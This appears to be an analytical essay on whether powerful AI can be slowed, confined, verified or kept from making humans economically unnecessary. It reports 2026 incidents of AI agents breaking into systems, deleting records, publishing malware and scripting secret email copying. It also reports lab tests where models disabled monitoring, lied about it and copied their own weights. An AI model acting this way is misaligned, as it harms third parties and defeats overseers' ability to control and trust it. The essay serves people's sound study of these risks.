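| 30 November | Anthropic | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the two reasons for the company's August pause. Steven Adler, a former employee who now works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

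On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed something closer to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the AI systems of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the three steps he proposed, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two depend on people it does not control.

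*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised to let in evaluators. Their work has already proved useful. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in actual use, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

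An agreement among the laboratories to slow down may also be illegal, because competitors who jointly decide to produce less can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a shared slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Laws written to protect customers from high prices could keep companies racing when all of them would rather slow down. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei also told Congress that voluntary measures would not be enough.

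Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research on more capable ones. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let regulators block training that does not meet safety standards.

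Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered the same day by proposing a limit on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control to get it, which few company heads have said about their main project. But UA.News points out that they did not explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

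Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check its delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software engineer, notes that only the company knew the original starting date and will decide when it is ready. Smaller-scale research and sales continued, and new versions of two models appeared on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The piece accepts that the company did postpone something, because it had told investors so in October in a document where a false statement carries legal risk.

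Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, makes a deeper complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to draw its competitors into a "race to the top" on safety by setting a good example. But to set that example it has to stay among the leaders, so it must race towards superintelligence and encourage others to do the same. The complaint is fair if Anthropic's safety standards are too low, as Mowshowitz believes. If they are high enough, the race could still leave everyone safer if competitors copy those standards.

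### The governments' choices

Governments did much less to slow anyone down. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves with internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

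A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither promised to limit anything.

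In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state press, reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later, when the presidents met in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

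Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told the leaders gathered there that his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Bessent announced the next day that both presidents had nevertheless agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The agreement restricts the military use of AI but not its development. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

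Xi's words could mean that China would accept mutual restraint, or they could be what a country that is behind would naturally say. A slowdown would hurt China less than the leading country, and China gives up nothing by calling for one. American chip limits are also ambiguous, because a government would impose them whether it only wanted to win or wanted time to slow down safely. Scher and Thiergart observe that if such limits worked and nobody could steal American models, the United States could control the most advanced AI through its own laws for a while, without a treaty.

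### What slowing first would cost

The argument from competition depends on how much a country loses by holding back alone. MIRI estimates that China would catch up about six months after an American halt, which makes the loss look severe. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to think that the US would lose less than this estimate suggests if it slowed down rather than halted.

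By its estimate, Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. They can train on those models' answers, copy methods that have already worked and buy similar training material more cheaply. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, their rivals would have six months' less progress to copy, so the real gap might hardly change.

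Limits on the computing power that American companies could use would shrink their lead, but ChinaTalk thinks they would probably keep some of it. This raises the score in the table for holding back while the rival builds, and a country with less to fear from holding back alone needs less trust in its rival to do so. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on copying, and stolen secrets could keep helping China. The argument also applies only to fairly short delays. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he still wants an agreement with China.

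### Whether the pauses count against Vinge

The four pauses count against the simplest version of his argument, that no competitor can ever risk slowing down. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet his own company gave up at least six weeks. That is about a fifth of the lead over China that ChinaTalk estimates. His company's pause was also the only one of the four that did not follow an incident, so companies do not always need an incident to make them pause.

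But Vinge wrote about the whole world, and the world did not slow down for long. The shortest pause lasted 11 days. While one company paused, the others kept working, and each company that paused meant to resume as soon as it had improved its safeguards. These pauses are therefore not evidence that the world is giving up the technology. In 1974, by contrast, biologists persuaded their whole field to wait.

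Vinge's strongest claim, that progress would continue even if every government were terrified, remains untested because no government has tried to forbid the technology. The American government has shown more fear of losing the race to build it than of the technology itself. Vinge and de Garis predicted this, but it is little evidence of what governments would do after a real catastrophe, when they might weigh the risks differently.

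The companies' statements are harder to interpret. Altman and Amodei both say they want everyone to slow down, but a company that cared most about winning would say the same, since it would gain if its competitors believed it and stopped. Letting outside evaluators work inside the building is better evidence, because the company has to give something up and will be exposed if it breaks its word. Governments could give similar evidence by letting each other's inspectors count the chips in their data centres, but neither the September agreement nor the one in Shenzhen provides for this.

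## Whether machines smarter than people could be steered or confined

Even if every ban fails because of rivalry, people might still keep control of the machines by shaping their goals or confining them. Vinge thought nobody could prevent superintelligence, but he believed people could influence how it began.

### Choosing how it starts

Vinge compares the arrival of superintelligence to an avalanche that a small push can set off. He writes that people are free to "establish initial conditions", though they may not know which conditions are right. He looks for the right ones in intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more intelligent. He suggests chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, decision-making tools that take guidance as well as give it, and direct connections between brains and computers.

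He had hoped to find a clearly safer route, but concluded only that such projects might give people more options. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

Amplification, one of his suggestions, keeps people in charge only while they still have something to contribute. It has since been tried in chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and for some years afterwards teams of a person and a computer could beat the best computers. Programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little.

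Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with the machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes tiny devices that would connect the brain to outside computers, so there would be no separate race of machines to lose control to. But he also predicts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. The biological part of a merged mind would then do almost none of the thinking. It might still set the goals, just as hunger, which comes from an old and simple part of the brain, can make a person stop work to eat. But engineers would have to make the machine part serve the biological part, which is the original problem of controlling a machine smarter than people.

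Moravec relied on law to control the machines. In his forecast, automated companies do nearly all the work and only humans can vote. Each company has powerful planning programs that propose what to do and much simpler ones that decide which results are desirable. People would write company law, including human rights and limits on monopoly, into the simpler programs so that the companies would have "no desire to cheat". He expected some creative interpretations of these laws at first, which people would correct. If an accident or human malice still produced a rogue company, "police" clauses would make the law-abiding companies refuse it services or use force against it.

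This plan can survive the failure of a few machines. But it depends on voters to set the companies' taxes and laws, and Moravec himself says the companies would manipulate these same people "like adults redirecting toddlers", building ever more accurate models of human psychology to win them as customers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people may be able to choose the order in which technologies arrive, even if they cannot stop any of them for good. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applies this to AI and wants methods for controlling superintelligent machines to be ready before the machines are.

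Bostrom's proposal doesn't require a permanent ban, because a delay could be enough. Amodei similarly says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But researchers may need powerful AI systems to test their methods of control. Better control also makes AI more useful to customers, which brings in money to build more powerful systems.

### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

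Drexler thought that people could confine a superintelligence and examine its results before using them. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with little access to the outside world, by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be a million days for the prisoner:

1,000,000 days ÷ 365 ≈ 2,700 years.

Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape. He also thought the comparison understated how hard it would be to confine a superintelligence, because the prisoner is only a fast human. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight, and a true superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above dogs.

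Extra time to think helps only if there is a way out. A prisoner in a cell with no door could think for 2,700 years and still be there. Thinking faster also makes waits feel longer. If the masters took an hour to answer a question, the prisoner would experience the wait as 114 years, and any experiment in the outside world would seem just as slow.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) point out that completely isolating a superintelligence gives up its benefits, while any communication with it carries some risk. They mention a proposal to let the machine answer only yes or no. A page of text holds about 16,000 bits, so people would need to ask about that many questions to get one page of information from the machine.

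They also cite a 2002 experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations. He persuaded his first two volunteers to let him out, although both had been sure they would refuse. He did not publish the conversations, and results from two volunteers are weak evidence of how trained guards would respond, but a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

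Drexler's plan would work best for answers that people can check without trusting the machine. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever its author, but nobody can check a plan to reorganise a country's economy that way. Confinement might therefore give people superhuman mathematics fairly safely, but not most other things they would want from a superintelligence.

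Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. This argument is convincing for weapons, where the owner gains by breaking the rules and other people suffer. It is less convincing for ordinary business, because customers will pay for some kinds of restraint. A bank, for example, would rather have a slightly less able machine than one that might empty its accounts.

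Moravec's police clauses are a partial answer, since law-abiding machines could outnumber an outlaw. If the rules halved each machine's power, and power added up, three law-abiding machines would be stronger than one outlaw of the same size. But an outlaw that could improve itself faster than the others might soon outgrow them.

### Whether anyone could switch it off

People could have a working off-switch and still be unable to use it because shutting the machine down would do too much harm. Warwick made this argument about automatic defences and the Internet, and predicted that people would "ultimately lose control altogether" as they gave the Internet more intelligence.

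Several accidents in November 2026 showed how much people already depend on computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports disruptions at Microsoft, United Airlines, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. The explanations so far are a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft, though the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact of his believed superintelligence could be responsible. If installing a router can disrupt air travel, few officials would be willing to switch off a system that ran all of it.

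However, people can prepare for a shutdown, as hospitals do by keeping generators. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, India's central bank proposed in June that banks and other firms it regulates should be able to override, suspend or deactivate their AI models. Several American banks are reportedly limiting what their AI agents can access. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September showed that a company can manage for a while without its most capable models. Warwick's argument becomes stronger as people get rid of the alternatives, but it doesn't apply to a new machine that nobody depends on yet.

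### Whether anyone could prove it safe

Alfonseca and colleagues prove mathematically that no checking program can correctly determine, for every program and the information it receives, whether that program will harm people.

The proof uses a result that Turing published in 1936. Suppose a predictor could tell, for every program, whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, for example running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no predictor can be right about every program.

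If a harmful action is added to the end of a harmless program, the combined program does harm only if the original part stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine, for every program, whether it stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

For example, the first part might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. Anyone who could say for certain whether the combined program was harmless would therefore know whether Goldbach was right.

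Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and would take in information as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem in every case.

People might still be able to check a particular, well-designed machine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, though a complicated system might still have consequences they did not foresee.

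A safety check also does not have to give an answer every time. Airport guards can refuse any bag they can't see through without deciding whether it contains a bomb. Similarly, a laboratory could refuse to run any AI system it couldn't prove safe. This policy would reject some harmless systems, but it is consistent with the theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using imaginary computers with only five internal states. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of these machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and programmers settled every remaining case and checked the proof by computer. The work took years, on machines far simpler than any AI system, but it shows that people can sometimes answer individual questions even when no general method exists.

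Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, want engineers to build AI from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that keep the whole safe. They also point out that the most common neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, always finish each calculation. Someone could in principle check such a network by trying every possible input. But even a network that reads 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has 2^1000 possible inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

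They therefore suggest a filter that checks each output before anyone receives it and replaces bad ones with safe ones. The filter would guarantee that every output passed its test, but somebody would have to write a test that detects harm. For a superintelligence, that test could have to assess plans that no human fully understands.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can check one fixed system at one moment. But he argues that no general method can show whether a machine that rewrites itself and is safe now will still be safe after its next change. A second AI could not solve this by supervising the first, because it would need checking too.

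Here too, the lack of a general method does not rule out a proof about a particular change. Engineers could forbid a machine to change itself until they had checked the new version. But these checks would take time, and a competitor that skipped them would improve its machines faster. The mathematics helps to explain why careful developers might fall behind, though it doesn't show that control is impossible.

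### How official reports describe loss of control

Some definitions of loss of control are much stricter than others. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This second definition could include a loss that lasts only a few hours.

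*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" both for AI systems actively undermining human control and for people giving it up without a struggle. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active cases, which they say would require systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and have access to something that lets them do harm.

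The tendency could arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned something that looked like the intended goal during training but was not.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. In laboratory tests, some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. One had copied what researchers told it were its own code and parameters to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they lost track of long tasks. They also often recognised when someone was testing them, so good behaviour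 in a test had become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### The cases of 2026

That assessment came before the main incidents of the year. In the cases below, AI agents acted outside their permitted limits, mostly during tests of their hacking ability.

| Developer | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 agents, mostly copies of a research prototype | Broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July and copied private test data |
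| Anthropic | An early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic | An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that real systems installed |
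| OpenAI | An agent in a case disclosed on 18 November | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI said the attack had not affected customer data or services, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI's technical report described the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test.

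California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports the state's claim that OpenAI had found at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits and had ignored earlier warnings. OpenAI disputes the accusations, on which no court has yet ruled, and says the whole industry faces similar risks.

In August, the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day over 30 days, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. This is weak evidence that AI systems had become harder to control, because people were also using more agents and had more reason to report problems after the Hugging Face attack. A rate per million tasks would be more informative.

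The developers' own assessments are alarming. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest rating on its scale, for hacking ability. The rating measures what Astra could do, not how likely it is to escape control. The same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet by secretly controlling computers connected to it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make its aims match what people intend.

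Hubinger knows the research well, but his figure is a personal judgement, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the odds. Amodei's warning is easier to test because it has a deadline. If his forecast is right, agents will be capable of such an attack by September 2027, though there may be no proof unless one happens.

### What these cases say about superintelligence

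Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the year's events "significant loss of control" and says OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. The events he describes fit the European definition but not the one used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes recent research as evidence about particular abilities, not proof that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

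None of the systems was a superintelligence, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any of them was trying to take power from people. The cases are also poor evidence that confinement is impossible. Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake, so its four incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of a machine's ability to escape from a well-secured system. The public also hears about the tests that went wrong, but not about all those in which confinement worked.

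But the cases are strong evidence that builders will not confine their machines well in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best engineers in the field and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, yet both failed to confine systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Careless testing would be at least as dangerous with a stronger machine, and probably more dangerous.

The delay at OpenAI is especially worrying because the company took eight days from the start of the attack to discover suspicious activity. In that time, a mind a million times faster than a human one could do about 22,000 years' worth of human thinking. A superintelligence might not be that fast, but people can't rely on an off-switch if they take a week to notice a problem.

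The cases also show that an AI system can cause harm without hating people or wanting power. It may break rules its designers took for granted while pursuing an ordinary goal, and greater ability gives it more ways to do so. This supports Vinge's concern about confinement more than Warwick's prediction of human slavery.

People who want to steer AI can reply that these failures came early enough to learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work and strengthened their safeguards. If developers had gone straight to superintelligence, they would have had no such warnings.

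Whether the lessons carry over depends on what the systems learn from being corrected. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising attempts to evade oversight can teach a model to hide them better. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the email scripts resulted from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions. A developer that sees fewer incidents will therefore need a way to tell whether its systems have become safer or only better at avoiding detection.

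## How people could lose control by becoming unnecessary

In the incidents of 2026, AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. People could also lose control to machines that do exactly as they are told, if they hand over so much work that nobody in power needs human help any more. Obsolescence means that the economy, armies and governments no longer need human work or judgement. It differs from loss of control because people who do no work might still be able to overrule the machines.

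### Moravec's pensioners

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expects robots to take over factories and farms, and computers to take over offices, until hardly any useful work is left for people. Shorter hours would not solve the problem, because the working day would have to shrink almost to nothing to keep everyone employed. People could still serve and entertain one another, but barbers and musicians depend on customers who earn money in industries such as farming, and the robots that replaced those customers would not buy their services. In the extreme case, Moravec writes, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

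The robots' owners would still receive profits, and everyone else might live by serving them, as craftsmen once served the gentry. Moravec doubts that a democratic majority would tolerate this. He expects voters to tax the robot industries and pay themselves a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He also mentions a proposal by James Albus, an American government engineer, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own the automated industries.

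Moravec calls the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain" and sees no reason to give it to robots. Voters' main job would be to protect their pensions, with help from the laws he wanted to build into robot companies. His examples of this life are Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers paid with oil money do much of the work. Citizens get free health care and education, and many have undemanding government jobs.

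These countries are awkward models for a plan that relies on voting, because people can evidently live comfortably there without being able to overrule their rulers. Saudis and Emiratis have little say in who governs them. Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution.

Vinge credits Drexler with the idea that nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, could do so much that governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". Drexler was not talking about AI, and Vinge cites him in passing while discussing the physical extinction of humanity. But the remark exposes a weakness in Moravec's plan. A vote counts only while the government obeys the result, and a government that needs nothing from its citizens has less reason to obey.

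### What the economy, culture and the state need people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn this worry into an argument with six steps.

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of the three can run without human work and thought.
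3. Both kinds of influence weaken as machines replace people.
4. Where there are already rewards for harming people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others. A company can use its profits to win favourable laws, for example, and the laws then increase its profits.
6. If all three drift far enough from what people want, humans can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

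People could lose control this way even if no AI system sought power and there were no sudden leap in ability. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors. Workers would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that machines might soon have, so people would depend on the machines even more.

Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she usually has money because somebody pays for her work. If machines do that work, businesses have less reason to produce what she wants. Kulveit and colleagues think people might still grow richer for a time while their share of the economy shrinks. In a worse case, machines would outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities would become too expensive.

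Culture depends on people because ideas need someone to believe them and pass them on. A belief that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm that ideas can do. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a belief could survive without human followers. An early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, developers trained later models on such text, and people could then easily get other companies' models to behave the same way. Sydney did little damage and was spread mostly by people, so it is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people.

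The argument about the state is stronger. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and those citizens can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after commanders declined to storm the parliament building. An army of machines might not refuse such an order. Kulveit and colleagues also correctly point out that states living on oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. Moravec was also right that such countries show life without work can be pleasant.

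Kulveit and colleagues base their main objection to pensions for everyone on this comparison. A pension replaces lost wages, but it makes people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. They call this shifting the burden, because people must then keep control of the government to be safe from the economy.

The argument that people could lose control by becoming unnecessary assumes that they have influence largely because others need them. History supports this only in part. Plantation owners in the American South depended on slaves yet treated them brutally. Retired people today do little paid work, yet elected governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. Being needed helps people who are free to withhold their work, but people can also be safe without being needed if others enforce their rights. The police officers, judges and officials who protect pensioners are human,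 though, and no society has yet shown whether such rights would last if machines held all those jobs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machines still needed people for important work, the third step would stop too.

### The wage ceiling

How soon people become unnecessary depends partly on the cost of the machines. Suppose a machine can do an hour's worth of a clerk's work for $0.50 of computing. An employer who pays the clerk $20 an hour could save $19.50 by switching. If the machine does the job equally well and anyone can rent one, the wage for that task cannot stay above $0.50. A minimum wage would not help the clerk, because the employer would use the machine.

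In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Because of this theory, known as comparative advantage, some people expect humans to benefit from trading with machines in the same way.

Suppose a chip can write 100 reports or translate 20 letters in an hour, while a person can write one report or translate one letter. The chip is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every letter it translates, while a person gives up only one. If there is only one chip, it should write reports and the person should translate. If reports sell for $10 each, using the chip to translate a letter would cost $50, so the person can charge almost that much.

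Now suppose that factories make so many chips that one rents for $10 an hour. A machine translation then costs $0.50, so the person can't charge more. Translating is still the person's best choice, since writing a report would earn only $0.10. People can therefore still use comparative advantage to choose their work, but it protects their wages only while chips are scarce.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a general version of this result. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. He considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. The amount of computing available then grows without limit. The highest wage for a skill is

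wage ceiling = computing needed to replace an hour of work × price of computing.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. If only people did a bottleneck job, their limited hours would hold back the rest of the economy, so machines eventually do all bottleneck work. People might keep some supplementary jobs, but employers would replace them unless their wages were below the cost of the machines.

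### Whether workers would be poorer

How bad a ceiling of $0.50 would be for workers depends on what $0.50 can buy. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much in real terms as they did before AGI. Suppose 1% of them moved to a region without AI and produced as much as they did before AGI. If markets already use everyone as productively as possible, this move cannot increase total output, so these workers must have been producing at least as much in the AI economy.

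However, the region would also need land and minerals, and machines might have made these more expensive. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages alone, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), adds that he compares full automation with no automation. Work today is partly automated, and many workers have high wages because machines do part of their work but cannot yet do the rest.

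*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how such workers could gain first and lose later. If machines do half the tasks in a hospital, each nurse can care for more patients and her time becomes more valuable, but if machines do nearly all the tasks, nurses compete for the few that remain. In a simulation Korinek describes in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and then plummet. The exact figure depends on his assumptions, but a long period of rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

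In the long run, wages depend on whether people run out of tasks that machines can't do. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks. In their model, wages collapse if there is a limit to how hard human tasks can get and machines reach it. They note that the brain's computing power is finite, which makes a limit plausible.

Even on Restrepo's optimistic assumptions, labour's share of national income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Workers could therefore be richer than today and still have almost no economic influence, and a strike would achieve nothing. Restrepo ends by observing that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the world he describes.

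### Work that people might keep

Customers may care who does the work. A phone can now beat the best human chess players, but people still watch humans play. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about athletes, whom spectators pay to see struggle and exert themselves. The wage ceiling does not apply here because a machine's performance is a different product. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch in most services, an argument that is more convincing for medicine than for sport. He asks who would refuse a superhuman team of therapists that never tires.

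Customers also need to know whether a person made what they are buying, so *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) proposes ways to prove it. This could protect novelists and potters, but only if customers can afford their work. Moravec's problem returns unless profits from the machines reach those customers.

Societies can also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Their examples include priests, judges and lawmakers, but some of these jobs would help people stay in control more than others. A government could ignore a strike by priests more easily than one by judges. Keeping human judges, police officers and soldiers would preserve some of the power to refuse, even if it did little for the average wage.

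Some jobs, such as building and nursing, may survive because machines cannot do them cheaply. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical work takes far more computing than mental work. People can then keep essential physical jobs for a long time, along with a share of the economy's income. Korinek estimates that purely mental work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy.

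Even easy tasks can be expensive to automate. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of jobs that involve looking at things, which found that people would remain cheaper than machines for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In a bakery with five bakers, for example, a camera system to check ingredients would save about $14,000 a year in wages but cost much more to install. But the calculation assumes that each business needs its own system. A general-purpose model that any baker could use through a phone would avoid most of that cost.

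*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion, arguing that people "will indeed be missed" because someone has to set goals, check the machines' work and take legal responsibility for it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fit this view, since they did all the engineering but human researchers rejected their results. But machines may also learn to check the work. And a person who is employed to approve thousands of decisions a day without understanding them has already lost control.

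### Whether votes and shares would be enough

People could also keep control as voters and owners. Restrepo suggests taxing the income from computing and sharing out the revenue, or treating computing power as a public resource like land. The law already protects owners who do no work, and shareholders receive dividends whether or not they are useful.

Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's highest court later upheld his decision. Alaskans could still vote and the money was still there, but the payment depended on a political decision that officials could change.

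Concentrated ownership is another danger. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. If a few owners or officials ran a country with obedient machines, most people would have lost control to them. This case is closest to Drexler's remark. Kulveit and colleagues think even the few could lose control in time, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely.

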